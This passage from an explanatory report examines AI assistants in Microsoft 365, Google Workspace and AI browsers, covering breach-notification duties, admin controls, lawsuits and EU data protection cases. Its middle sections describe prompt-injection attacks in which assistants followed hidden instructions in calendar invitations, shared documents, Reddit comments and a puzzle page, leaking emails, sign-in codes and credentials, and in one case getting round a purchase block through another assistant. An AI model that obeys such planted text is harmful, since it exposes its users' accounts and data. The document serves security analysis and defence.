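- The controller, here the hospital, must notify the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it takes longer, it must explain why.

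Only the hospital, as the controller, can use the exception for unlikely risk. This makes sense because Microsoft doesn't know whether an email concerns a psychiatric diagnosis or something harmless. If the risk to patients is high, the hospital must tell them too. Even if it decides not to notify anyone, it must document the breach, and the regulator may ask to see the record. According to the EDPB, failing to make a required notification can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

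The hospital's deadline depends on when it became "aware". The EDPB says this happens when a controller is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. Suppose the administrator confirms from the log at noon on Thursday, February 5, that Copilot read patients' emails. If the hospital can't rule out a risk, it must notify the regulator by noon on Sunday, February 8, more than a week before the first press report.

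The hospital might have even less time. Recording Law's *GDPR Data Breach Notification* explains that a controller becomes aware of a processor's breach when it receives the processor's notice. If the advisory counts as that notice, the 72 hours run from February 3. The hospital could object that Microsoft announced a service problem without saying it might be a data breach. It would be safer to send the regulator an incomplete notification, which the GDPR allows, and add details later.

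Whether Microsoft met its own duty depends on what it knew between January 21 and February 3. If it had only a few unclear complaints, a thirteen-day wait may be defensible. If an engineer had already reproduced the fault, making customers wait is hard to justify.

In the NHS, a notice may have to pass through more organizations. Under the NHS's Copilot policy, NHS England and each organization that introduces Copilot are joint controllers, Accenture is the processor and Microsoft is a sub-processor. A hospital could therefore depend on Microsoft, Accenture and NHS England to pass on a warning about its own emails.

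### What customers still didn't know

Microsoft did not say how many customers the fault had affected and warned that the scope could change during its investigation, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*. On February 18, Microsoft said it was contacting "a subset" of affected users. It didn't answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries inside organizations and whether Copilot had sent any data out.

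The hospital needs to know which of its own labeled emails Copilot processed and when, while the total number would interest journalists and regulators. Microsoft runs the audit system and could have prepared a list of these emails for each affected customer. Instead, each administrator had to work out what to search for, even at small clinics that had never searched an audit log.

### When an admin control moves responsibility

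On February 12, an administrator asked in Microsoft's support forum how vulnerable the company's data protection was if a code error could defeat it (Banerjee, 2026, in *If emails marked with sensitivity labels can become available to Copilot*). A volunteer moderator replied that nothing can protect data from changes in code, at Microsoft or anywhere else. Suppliers can't rule out such errors, as he says, but they can make them easier to notice.

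This affects how much we can fairly expect of the hospital. It would have to explain why it let Copilot read patients' emails if it had never written a DLP rule, but once it had written the rule correctly, it had done all the control allowed. An admin control moves responsibility to an organization only if the control works and the organization can notice when it fails. Here the control failed, and until February 3 the hospital could have noticed only by testing it or by questioning an answer that looked normal.

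Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, recommends that organizations test whether Copilot obeys their labels and rules. The hospital could keep a labeled email about an invented patient in Sent Items and another in Drafts, and ask Copilot about them every week. This test takes a few minutes and would have exposed the fault. Few administrators would have thought to test a rule folder by folder before February 2026, so it would be harsh to blame the hospital for not doing so, but a hospital that still relies on the rule without testing it has a weaker excuse.

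Microsoft could run the same test automatically for every customer and alert administrators when it fails. The need for this has grown since February. Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026) reported in June that NHS England planned to complete the rollout by October. If the rule fails again, patients will complain to their hospital, and the liability limits in the hospital's contract will partly determine how much it can recover from Microsoft.

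## Google Workspace: Gemini included in the subscription

Suppose the building firm used Google Workspace instead of Microsoft 365. Workspace is Google's office suite, which includes Gmail, Docs, Drive and Meet, and its assistant is Gemini. Before 2025, the firm would have had to buy an add-on to use Gemini in those apps, at $20 or $30 per person per month according to 9to5Google. On January 15, 2025, Google stopped selling the add-ons, included Gemini in its Business and Enterprise plans and raised their prices (Google, 2025). Staff could now use Gemini to summarize emails, draft documents, take meeting notes and answer questions about their files.

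On an annual contract, Business Starter went from $6 to $7 per person per month, Business Standard from $12 to $14, and Business Plus from $18 to $22, as listed in 9to5Google's *Google fully details 2025 Workspace price increase*. Customers on monthly terms pay somewhat more. According to CRN's *Google Workspace Gemini AI Price Changes*, their prices rose by 17 to 22 percent, and existing customers began paying the new prices on March 17, 2025.

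A firm of thirty people with an annual Business Standard contract would pay $720 more a year if it had no Gemini add-on before the change, and $6,480 less if it had been buying the cheaper add-on. Google's announcement mentions no cheaper plan without Gemini. A firm that stayed with Workspace can't easily say that it never acquired the assistant, since it paid for Gemini, but it hardly decided to let an AI system read its email just by renewing its subscription.

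### Who can turn Gemini off

Google turned the Gemini features on by default. According to its March 2025 instructions, only administrators with an Enterprise Standard or Enterprise Plus plan could turn them off for individual services, such as Gmail or Meet. Schoon reported in *Most Google Workspace admins can’t disable Gemini without talking to support* that many administrators, including some who said they had Enterprise plans, found no such switch in their settings. Some got one by contacting Google support, which could unlock a hidden menu.

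Google has since extended the switch to several education editions and added Calendar to the services it covers, but the Business plans still do not have it. Administrators who have the switch can set it separately for each service and each department or group of users.

If an administrator turns Gemini off for Drive, staff can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a file in Drive. The switch controls where people can use Gemini but doesn't limit what it can read, so a law firm can't protect client files stored in Drive just by turning Gemini off there. Turning off the separate Gemini app doesn't help either, because it doesn't affect Gemini inside Gmail and Docs.

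### Smart features

Firms on Business plans have a less direct way to keep Gemini out. Gemini works inside Workspace only for people who have turned on "smart features", Google's name for functions that use people's content and activity to personalize their apps. These have three settings. One covers features within Gmail, Chat and Meet, such as suggested replies. Another covers features that work across Workspace, including Gemini. The third lets other Google products use Workspace data.

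Smart features are off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default everywhere else. An administrator can choose a different default, but each user can override it. The table shows how these settings combine for the clerk.

| The firm's situation | What the clerk finds |
|---|---|
| Business plan in Ohio; nobody has changed anything | Gemini works until she turns smart features off |
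| Business plan in Manchester; nobody has changed anything | Gemini doesn't work until she turns smart features on |
| Business plan in Ohio; the bookkeeper has set the default to off | Gemini doesn't work until she turns smart features on |
| Enterprise Standard plan; the administrator has turned Gemini off for Gmail | No Gemini in Gmail, whatever she chooses, but Gemini in other apps can still use her email |

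On a Business plan, then, the clerk decides whether to turn the setting on. If she does, she agrees to let Workspace use her content, much of which belongs to the firm or concerns its customers. The firm can forbid this, but it has no setting to enforce the rule.

The same setting also controls functions that have little to do with Gemini, such as adding flight bookings from Gmail to the calendar and improving search in Drive. A user can have these functions without Gemini only if her employer has one of the plans with a separate switch for it. Google could solve this by giving Gemini its own setting in every plan.

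### The lawsuit over Gmail, Chat and Meet

Two Google users sued over the default setting in the United States. According to the National Law Review, they allege that Google used to let people opt in to Gemini's smart features but turned them on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around October 10, 2025. They argue that this broke a California law against recording confidential communications without consent.

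Google denies wrongdoing. In January 2026 it asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs did not claim that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm (Clough, 2026, *Google Moves To Toss Privacy Suit Alleging AI Spying*). Judge Noel Wise agreed on July 7, writing that the plaintiffs "have not alleged that their own data has been impacted by Gemini tracking" (Reuters, 2026, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*). She allowed them to amend their complaint, and MLex's *Gmail users file​d amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported in August that they had done so. Nobody seems to have reported a ruling on the amended complaint by early December.

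The judge decided that people can't sue in federal court over what an assistant could have read unless they plausibly allege what it did read. She did not decide whether Google may turn Gemini on by default. The rule is reasonable because courts would otherwise have to hear cases about every new feature, but it is hard to meet when Google runs the system and users can't see what Gemini opened on their behalf.

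The judge also refused to consider an order against Google, partly because, as the litigation lawyer Wen explains, the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by disabling the feature. This reasoning makes sense for people suing over their own accounts, but not for a customer who emailed the building firm about a disputed invoice, because he can't change the settings in the clerk's mailbox.

### Schools and Google Search

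Google left its education plans out of the January 2025 change. But in August 2026 it made Gemini available to students of all ages in Classroom, its program for assigning and collecting schoolwork (Google, 2026). ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) describes an outcry over Google's decision to switch the chatbot on for many schoolchildren. Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that school districts could turn Gemini off at any time, according to Education Week (2026).

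On November 3, Google reversed the default. From early 2027, Gemini will be off for schoolchildren's accounts until an administrator turns it on. But Google will treat its search engine the same way, so a school that refuses the AI tools will also lose Google Search for its students. Chris Phillips, who runs Google's education business, said this is because "Search and AI are deeply integrated" (quoted in McNeal, 2026, *Google is making it harder for schools to say no to AI*).

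Schools have so far been able to turn Gemini off and keep Search, which suggests that Google could go on offering this, although a school that wants no AI at all might also object to the AI in Google's search results. Formally, a head teacher has more control than in August, because nothing happens until she agrees. But if she refuses because she thinks Gemini is wrong for ten-year-olds, her pupils now also lose the search engine they know.

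On December 1, lawyers for parents and students filed a class action in Texas. They want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products, and they accuse the company of using its dominance in schools to force those features on pupils, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026). Tech Justice Law is one of the groups bringing the case, and the court has not yet tested the claims.

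### A calendar invitation with instructions in it

Gemini has the same problem with strangers' text as Copilot. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) is the best-known demonstration. The researchers tested Gemini's website, its mobile app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needed just the victim's email address.

In a typical attack, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions to Gemini in its title. When the victim asked Gemini what meetings she had, it fetched her calendar and read the title along with the rest. Some of the instructions were to wait until she typed something like "thanks" and then act. Other attacks used emails or shared documents.

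The researchers demonstrated 14 scenarios of five types. In the mildest type, the instructions affected only the current conversation, for example by making Gemini show the user offensive text or a phishing message. Other types planted false information in Gemini's long-term memory, misused a tool to delete calendar events, or called on another part of the assistant to open the windows in a smart home. The fifth type made Gemini launch other apps on Android phones. One such attack started a Zoom call that filmed the user, and another sent the attacker the titles of her meetings by opening a web address that contained them.

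To rate the danger, the team adapted a method the car industry uses for cyberattacks. They scored each scenario's impact by its worst consequence for the victim's money, safety, privacy or daily life. They scored its likelihood by averaging six factors, including the equipment, skill and time an attacker would need. They rated four scenarios critical: filming the user, opening her windows, stealing her emails and spreading a worm through her contacts. They rated two more very high, four high, three medium and one low. The paper gives the share rated high or above as 73 percent, but its listed ratings come to 10 of 14, or 71 percent.

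These ratings reflect how easy an attack would be, and nobody counted how often such attacks happen. Turning on someone's lights is rated high because it is easy, though it does little damage. The stolen emails and meeting titles are a bigger concern for an employer.

### Google's defenses

The researchers reported their findings in February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It has published five kinds of defense for Gemini:

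- classifiers that look for injected instructions
- reminders that tell the model to keep to the user's task
- filters that remove suspicious links and formatting from answers
- requests for the user's confirmation before sensitive actions
- notices that tell users when Google has blocked an attack

According to Nassi and colleagues, these defenses either didn't work or weren't yet in place during their tests. Google then strengthened the confirmations, link filters and classifiers for all users. In its reply, Google called the attacks "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on its own product.

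It is hard to say how much the defenses help. Google said it had validated them through extensive internal testing, but its statement in the paper gives no figures. The researchers estimated that the risks could fall to between very low and medium, but their estimate was for measures they had proposed themselves, which only partly overlap with Google's list. They assumed these measures would make attacks harder and did not test them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, but that competition tested models, not Google's finished products.

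Nassi and colleagues also advise users to give the assistant as few permissions as possible, but they don't want to rely on this because most users aren't security experts. That seems right, since even if the clerk is careful about what she connects to Gemini, she can't avoid reading her calendar, and anyone with her address can put something in it.

### GeminiJack and later flaws

In June 2025, the security company Noma found a similar flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's data. This is a different product from the discontinued Workspace add-on of the same name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attack, which Noma called GeminiJack. An attacker shared a document containing hidden instructions. When an employee's ordinary search later brought up the document, the assistant followed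 the instructions, searched everything the employee could access for sensitive terms, and sent the results out through an image, as in EchoLeak.

The flaw arose because the search system, like Copilot's, passed outsiders' documents to the model together with the company's own. Google changed how the assistant works with its search and indexing systems. It also fully separated Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same flaw, from Gemini Enterprise. Noma reported the flaw on the day it found it, and SC Media says the two companies had resolved it by November, about five months later. The public learned of it on December 8.

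Google made these changes in its own services, and the reports mention nothing that customers had to do. Google hasn't published the technical details of the fix. An organization has to choose which data sources Gemini Enterprise may search, so a company that had left out its personnel files would have kept them out of the attacker's reach. The building firm never makes such a choice with Gemini in Gmail.

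Two more flaws in Google's AI products became public in 2026. The security company Tenable (2026) had told Google in December 2025 that an attacker could share an AI assistant with someone at another organization and collect the data that person asked it for. Google put the flaw in its S1 category within a week and planned a fix for March 6. The other flaw could have let attackers trick a chatbot's users into giving them passwords or financial data. Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026) reports that Varonis found it in November 2025 and that Google patched it seven months later, in June 2026. Google knew of no harm to customers and told them, "No customer action is required."

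### Gemini and Copilot compared

A small firm can remove Copilot more easily than Gemini. Microsoft lets an administrator remove Copilot Chat for all users. On a Google Business plan, the administrator can only change the default for smart features, and staff can change it back. Administrators at large Google customers can override the user's choice.

Google's settings are easy to understand for those who have them, with one switch per service and the option to treat departments differently. Microsoft divides its controls more by function, with separate ones for web search and Cowork actions, for example. That suits an organization more concerned about particular abilities than particular apps, but there are more settings to find.

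Both companies keep records that an administrator can search after an incident. In a June guide for schools, Google (2026) says that administrators can retrieve even "temporary" chats, which users don't see in their history, through Vault, its archive for Workspace data. This helps a school investigate what a pupil asked, though pupils may not expect anyone to be able to read a "temporary" chat. After a data leak, an administrator also needs to know which files the assistant opened. Microsoft's audit log records this, but a saved chat doesn't necessarily show it. A firm choosing between the two should ask Google for an example of the equivalent record, because it would need one to tell customers whether an attacker might have seen their data.

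## Assistants in browsers: Chrome, Edge, Comet and Atlas

Gemini in Gmail works with the clerk's email and files. Gemini in Chrome can read the web pages she has open, and some browser assistants can also click, type and send messages on those pages. She uses her browser to sign in to the firm's bank, its payroll service and its suppliers' ordering systems, so an assistant in the browser can reach systems unconnected to Google or Microsoft.

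### Working inside the clerk's accounts

When the clerk signs in to the bank, her browser receives a session token, a code that it sends with every later request so that she doesn't have to keep entering her password. An assistant that opens the bank's website in the same browser is signed in as well. The bank treats the assistant's clicks as hers and will probably record that she made them.

Browsers have long protected such sessions with the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading another. An assistant can read both a hostile page in one tab and the payroll in the next, because it is designed to work across websites. According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes*, Gemini in Chrome can see up to ten open tabs at once. If one tab contains hidden instructions and the model follows them, the attacker can get at the other tabs without breaking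 the same-origin policy.

Attackers can also get data out through a browser assistant more easily. To steal data through Copilot in Outlook, they had to find a route that Microsoft had failed to block, such as an image. A browser assistant that can post a comment or send an email already provides a route, and the platform can't close it without removing a feature that users want. In ordinary use, such an assistant meets all three of Willison's conditions for a leak.

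### Browsers the firm runs and browsers staff install

Google added Gemini to Chrome and Microsoft added Copilot to Edge, browsers that many organizations already used. Comet, from the AI search company Perplexity, and Atlas, from OpenAI, are separate browsers that an employee had to install.

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 and announced its closure nine months later, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives August 9, 2026 as the last day and directs users to the ChatGPT desktop app and a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is also an extension, a small program that adds functions to a browser. An administrator who looks only for unfamiliar browsers will therefore miss assistants that staff have added to Chrome.

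### A Reddit comment that took over a Comet user's account

In *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), Chaikin and Sahib described an attack on Comet. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant for it.

The attacker hid instructions in a Reddit comment. The user opened the discussion and clicked Comet's button to summarize the page. Comet passed part of the page to its model without separating it from her request, and the model followed the hidden instructions. It looked up the email address on her Perplexity account, had Perplexity send a one-time sign-in code to that address, read the code in her Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over her Perplexity account.

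The user had to be signed in to Gmail and ask for a summary of that page, but after that she didn't have to click or approve anything. The attacker didn't need his own website, because anyone can comment on Reddit.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25. Perplexity's first fix, made within two days, was incomplete, but by August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone. After publishing the details on August 20, Brave found that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack and reported it again. Perplexity reacted quickly, but users who had heard only about the fix would have overestimated their safety.

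### A puzzle that rewarded wrong answers

The browser security company LayerX tried a different trick on Atlas, Comet, three smaller browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Claude in Chrome. Its web page had a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Once an assistant had worked out that the usual rules didn't apply, the next instruction was to open another address and copy some text. That address led to the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and the text contained login details for a server. All six assistants copied the details and passed them on.

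The user had to visit the page and ask the assistant to play, which few people would do at work. The user also had to be signed in to GitHub, with login details in a readable file there. LayerX used a harmless file for the test. LayerX argues that an attacker could create the same false context through prompt injection or by tampering with the assistant's memory, which would make the attack more practical.

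*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results on June 24. LayerX had notified the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies had not replied after nearly eight months. Anthropic tried to fix it, but LayerX found that the patch didn't work.

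### One extension, five assistants

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the security company Forever Security published BragJack, an attack on the assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that each assistant has two parts. One runs in the browser and can see the screen and take actions. The other runs on the assistant developer's servers and sends instructions to the first through a single trusted web page. An extension isn't supposed to control the part in the browser, but it can change web pages, so Weizman's extension changed the trusted page and sent its own instructions from there.

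The attack works only if the attacker's extension is already running in the victim's browser with two common permissions. One lets it alter web pages, as ad blockers do, and the other lets it change the browser's network traffic. The table shows what Forever Security said the extension could do in each product and how the vendor responded. The payments are bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws.

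| Product | What the extension could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files on the computer, take screenshots, turn on the camera and microphone | Google fixed it in early January 2026 and paid $7,000 |
| Comet | Read files and browsing history, take screenshots, control the assistant's actions | Perplexity paid $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | Control the assistant's actions | Microsoft fixed it on July 2, 2026 and paid $5,000 |
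| Opera Neon | Control the assistant's actions | Opera paid $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the assistant's actions | Anthropic paid $600 |

In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) calls the BragJack technique "Prompt Forcing" and distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection. In the Comet attack, the model treated a stranger's text as part of the user's request, and a more resistant model might not have followed it. In BragJack, the instructions arrive through the vendor's own channel, so a better model may not detect anything wrong. The vendor has to keep extensions away from the trusted page, and the firm can help by deciding which extensions its staff may install.

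### Asking the user first

Vendors rely partly on asking users to confirm actions. Google Cloud says that auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites, pauses before it makes a purchase or sends an email. Chaikin and Sahib recommend confirmations too. They also want the browser to check each action the model proposes against the user's request, and to keep the mode in which an assistant acts separate from everyday browsing.

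An independent check would have worked well against the Comet attack, because summarizing a Reddit discussion doesn't require opening Gmail. It would have helped less if the clerk had asked the assistant to deal with her email, because almost anything it did in the mailbox could then have looked like part of the task.

In August 2026, the security company Zenity showed how such safeguards can fail. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that Zenity's researchers hijacked five assistants, including Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge, with ordinary content such as emails and calendar invitations. With Claude in Chrome, they needed only a prepared email and a request to summarize the inbox. They copied the victim's Gmail messages and shared her Google Drive with the attacker, even when Claude was set to ask before acting. OpenAI had prevented Atlas from clicking Amazon's final purchase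 button, so Atlas asked Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order.

Some vendors issued patches, while others said their products were working as intended. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, OpenAI acknowledged the report on Atlas and Anthropic classified the ones on Claude as "informative", but neither had fixed the problems by the time Zenity published them. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026), Zenity's chief technology officer, argues that the assistants' broad powers "are design choices, not vulnerabilities" and that vendors rely mainly on training the model to behave safely. He has a commercial interest, since Zenity sells security for AI agents, but the vendors' replies partly support him. A vendor that calls such behavior intended has accepted a risk on its customers' behalf.

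Training does seem to be working better. The Decoder reported clean browser results for Claude Opus 5, while Zenity's attacks may have worked on older models, since Zenity told Anthropic about them in December 2025 and January 2026. LayerX and Zenity also show only that an attack can succeed, not how often. A firm would need to know how often the finished product, with its confirmations and other limits, fails against a persistent attacker.

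### What an administrator can set

In September 2025, Google (2025) told Workspace administrators that Gemini in Chrome would be on by default unless they had already disabled the Gemini app or the Chrome setting. In March 2026, Google (2026) announced the same default for a rollout to all Workspace plans. In May 2026, Google's help page for administrators, *Gemini in Chrome*, listed dozens of supported countries and territories, none of them in Europe.

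Gemini in Chrome works only if both the Gemini app setting and a Chrome policy called GeminiSettings are on, so an administrator can remove it by turning off either one. Small firms have more control over Gemini in Chrome than in Gmail, where Google's Business plans have no switch for it.

Google has been more careful with auto browse. It first released the feature to people outside organizations, and Google Cloud later announced that administrators could turn it on for eligible Workspace users. In May, Google's help page still said that managed users couldn't use it.

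| Control in Chrome | Default | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini app setting and GeminiSettings | On | Personal accounts, if the firm has set the policy only for work accounts |
| GeminiActOnWebSettings, for auto browse | An administrator turns it on, according to Google Cloud | Gemini can still read pages and answer questions |
| Lists of sites where auto browse may or may not act | No sites listed | Misuse of any site the firm allows |
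| Lists of allowed and blocked extensions | Staff can install extensions | An approved extension that turns malicious in an update |

The site lists may be the most valuable of these controls. If the clerk's assistant can act only on two suppliers' ordering sites, hidden instructions can't make it transfer money at the bank, even if they fool the model. But the lists cover only auto browse, so the firm can't rely on them to stop Gemini from reading a page the clerk has open.

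According to Google's *Set Chrome policies for users or browsers*, policies set for users apply on any device when they sign in with a work account, but not when they sign in with a personal one. Policies set for an enrolled browser apply on that computer whether or not anyone signs in. The bookkeeper should therefore enroll the firm's computers. Otherwise the clerk can get the assistant back by switching to her private Gmail account, perhaps without meaning to get around the policy.

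Edge is built on Chromium, the same code as Chrome, and gives administrators similar lists for extensions and websites. Another Microsoft policy controls whether Copilot in Edge can read the open page. According to Morales in *Comet policies and controls*, Comet accepts more than 500 Chromium policies, including lists of extensions and sites. An organization has to apply them through device management, so they have no effect on an unmanaged laptop where a clerk has installed Comet herself.

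As with Copilot, none of the Chrome controls in the table lets the firm give the assistant a standing instruction.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

In late 2025, the consulting firm Gartner told chief information security officers that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future," according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists prompt injection among the risks, along with problems that don't require an attacker. For example, an assistant could make expensive purchases by mistake, or employees could tell it to complete their security training.

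Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025) called a blanket ban futile because the technology had "already infiltrated every corner of the enterprise". That is a fair point about Chrome and Edge, which a firm can hardly do without, but it is less convincing for Comet because an administrator can stop staff from installing programs on the firm's computers.

The two groups have also become more alike. Chrome now has a panel that answers questions about the page and a function that acts on websites, which make it much like the products Gartner warned about. A firm that follows Gartner's advice today has to turn off parts of its existing browser and block extensions that would bring them back. A small firm could reasonably apply the advice more narrowly, by letting the assistant summarize public pages but not act in accounts that hold money or customer data.

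### Who answers for a hijacked assistant

Suppose the clerk installs Comet on her work laptop and asks it to summarize a forum discussion about roofing. A hidden comment in the discussion makes Comet post a customer's address and bank details. The customer will complain to the building firm, which held his data and gave the clerk the laptop. Referring him to Perplexity won't satisfy him, and the firm probably has no contract with Perplexity.

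How much the firm can blame the clerk depends on what it had told her. If it had clearly banned AI browsers and she got around the ban, she bears some responsibility. If everyone at the firm installs whatever they like, the firm left the choice to her. Perplexity bears some responsibility in either case, because it built a browser in which a request for a summary could lead the assistant to open her mailbox.

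Employees don't choose an assistant that arrives with a browser update. Google stated in its September 2025 notice that the compliance certifications covering the Gemini app did not yet apply to Gemini in Chrome. Those certifications covered several security standards and HIPAA, the US law on health privacy. A clinic that had approved the Gemini app because of that coverage could have received, by default, an assistant without it in the browser where staff open patient records.

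The clinic would still have to answer to its patients, and it had received a notice and a switch to turn the feature off. But Google knew about the certification gap and turned the feature on anyway, when it could have waited for the certifications and launched later. Google therefore deserves most of the blame for customers who never noticed.

Administrators can also create such a gap themselves. According to Google's help page, staff without a qualifying Workspace edition can use Gemini in Chrome only if the administrator gives them access under consumer terms. A firm that does this would have to explain its own decision to customers whose data was on the web page.

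### When the clerk approved the action

TechWyse's *Google Brings Gemini-Powered Auto Browse and Shadow IT Detection to Chrome Enterprise* presents asking users to confirm actions as an advantage for companies, because users "retain final approval over automated actions". But if something goes wrong, the confirmation also leaves a record that the user agreed.

Suppose a forged email leads the assistant to replace a supplier's bank details, and the assistant then asks the user to approve a payment. She has a fair chance of catching the fraud if the request shows the new account number and states that it came from an outside email that morning. If the request states only that the payment to the usual supplier is ready, her click is poor evidence that she accepted the risk. The vendor should answer for what the request leaves out, because the vendor designs it.

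The firm decides how many such messages she must handle. Someone who approves forty a day will probably stop reading them. The firm can also require a colleague to phone the supplier whenever bank details change, which protects against invoice fraud whether a person or an assistant entered the number.

Asking before a payment or an email may also be too late to protect data. In LayerX's test, the trouble began when the assistant read the login details. LayerX suggests that browsers ask before reading anything in an account the user is signed in to. That would protect more data, but the clerk would have to answer many more questions.

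In Zenity's attack on Claude, the mode that asks before acting did not stop the theft, so a confirmation feature doesn't prove that the user approved what happened. Before a firm lets an assistant act in its accounts, it should ask whether the vendor records the exact message the employee saw and what she clicked.

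## Data protection cases: who answers for staff and customer data

EU data protection law gives an organization duties long before a leak leads to any dispute with the platform over defaults and confirmation messages. As controller, the organization must know what personal data its software collects and why, even if another company designed the software and doesn't disclose the details. The European Commission failed to meet this duty with Microsoft 365, and Dutch universities needed well over a year to get enough information about Copilot to stop advising against it.

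### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks whether EU institutions obey data protection law. It began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021 and decided on March 8, 2024 that the Commission had broken Regulation 2018/1725, the GDPR's counterpart for EU institutions. The case concerned the office suite, not Copilot, but the duties the EDPS enforced apply to any service that processes personal data for a customer. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 breached data protection law* notes that the GDPR places equivalent requirements on private companies.

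EDPS's *European Commission’s use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024) lists several infringements by the Commission. Its contract with Microsoft did not specify clearly enough which types of personal data Microsoft could collect for which purposes, and the Commission had not ensured that Microsoft acted only on its documented instructions. The Commission had also not identified which data went to which recipients outside the European Economic Area. It also failed to ensure that Microsoft and its subcontractors would disclose data to others only where EU law, or a foreign law with equivalent protection, required it.

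The first group shows how a customer can break the law through ignorance. Microsoft's contract defined "Service Generated Data" as data that Microsoft generates or derives by operating an online service. In its full decision, the EDPS (2024) called such descriptions circular because they give the data's source but not its contents. The Commission's impact assessment recorded that Microsoft published no inventory of this data, saying that the design was proprietary and disclosure would be a security risk. When the EDPS asked what the data was, the Commission said it understood the data to be "logs".

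Microsoft later supplied some excerpts from the logs, but the EDPS considered these a selected sample from which it could learn nothing about the rest. The EDPS asked only for the types of personal data, such as email addresses or device numbers, not a description of every dataset. This seems a modest requirement, since a controller that doesn't know what its supplier collects can't explain it to staff or judge whether it is necessary.

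The EDPS addressed its orders to the Commission, not to Microsoft. By December 9, 2024, the Commission had to stop all data flows resulting from its use of Microsoft 365 to Microsoft and its subcontractors in countries without an adequacy decision, the EU's formal finding that a country protects personal data well enough. By the same date, it had to map its remaining transfers and change its contract and technical arrangements so that Microsoft processed data only for specified purposes. The EDPS also reprimanded the Commission.

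Microsoft took part in the proceedings and objected that findings about past facts would needlessly harm its reputation and business. The EDPS replied that controllers could otherwise escape any finding by stopping an infringement once an investigation began. The Commission and Microsoft then challenged the decision in court, as heise online's *Microsoft 365* reports.

### How the case closed

On July 11, 2025, the Supervisor wrote to the Commission's IT department to close the case. In *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission’s use of Microsoft 365*, Wiewiórowski (2025) found the Commission "now in control of what happens" in its use of the suite. The Commission had specified the types of data and the purposes, and had given binding instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its subcontractors. It had also taken measures to keep these limits in place if Microsoft changed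 how the services work. Such measures would matter a great deal for a bundled assistant, which can gain access to a mailbox from one month to the next.

Microsoft had also finished its EU Data Boundary, which keeps most processing of European customers' data in the EU and the European Free Trade Association countries, and was moving more of the staff and data centers involved into the EU. The amended contract named the countries outside the EEA where data could go. For transfers to countries without an adequacy decision, the Commission could rely on an exception for important reasons of public interest, and the documents showed that such transfers were rare and limited.

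According to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), the closure does not confirm that the Commission complies with provisions the investigation did not examine. Some of the measures were scheduled but not yet carried out. An organization therefore can't cite the letter as proof that Microsoft 365 is lawful, let alone that Copilot is.

The EDPS had little choice but to order the Commission to fix a product that Microsoft had built, because it supervises EU institutions. The order worked because the Commission had a strong reason to press Microsoft for changes, and Microsoft made them. The Commission then offered the improved terms to other EU institutions that use the same agreement. But the case took more than four years from the start of the investigation to the closing letter, even though the Commission is one of the largest public customers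 Microsoft could have. If a national regulator gave a firm of thirty people the same order, the firm would probably have to stop using the software. The GDPR also lets national regulators act against processors directly, which makes more sense than correcting customers one at a time when a fault affects all of them.

### SURF's assessment of Copilot

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. This written analysis describes the processing and its purposes, assesses whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to people and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before the processing starts. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) using Microsoft 365 as an example* explains that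 using Microsoft 365 does not automatically require a DPIA, because the risk depends on the modules, licenses and settings. An employer that lets Copilot search everyone's email would be wise to do one anyway.

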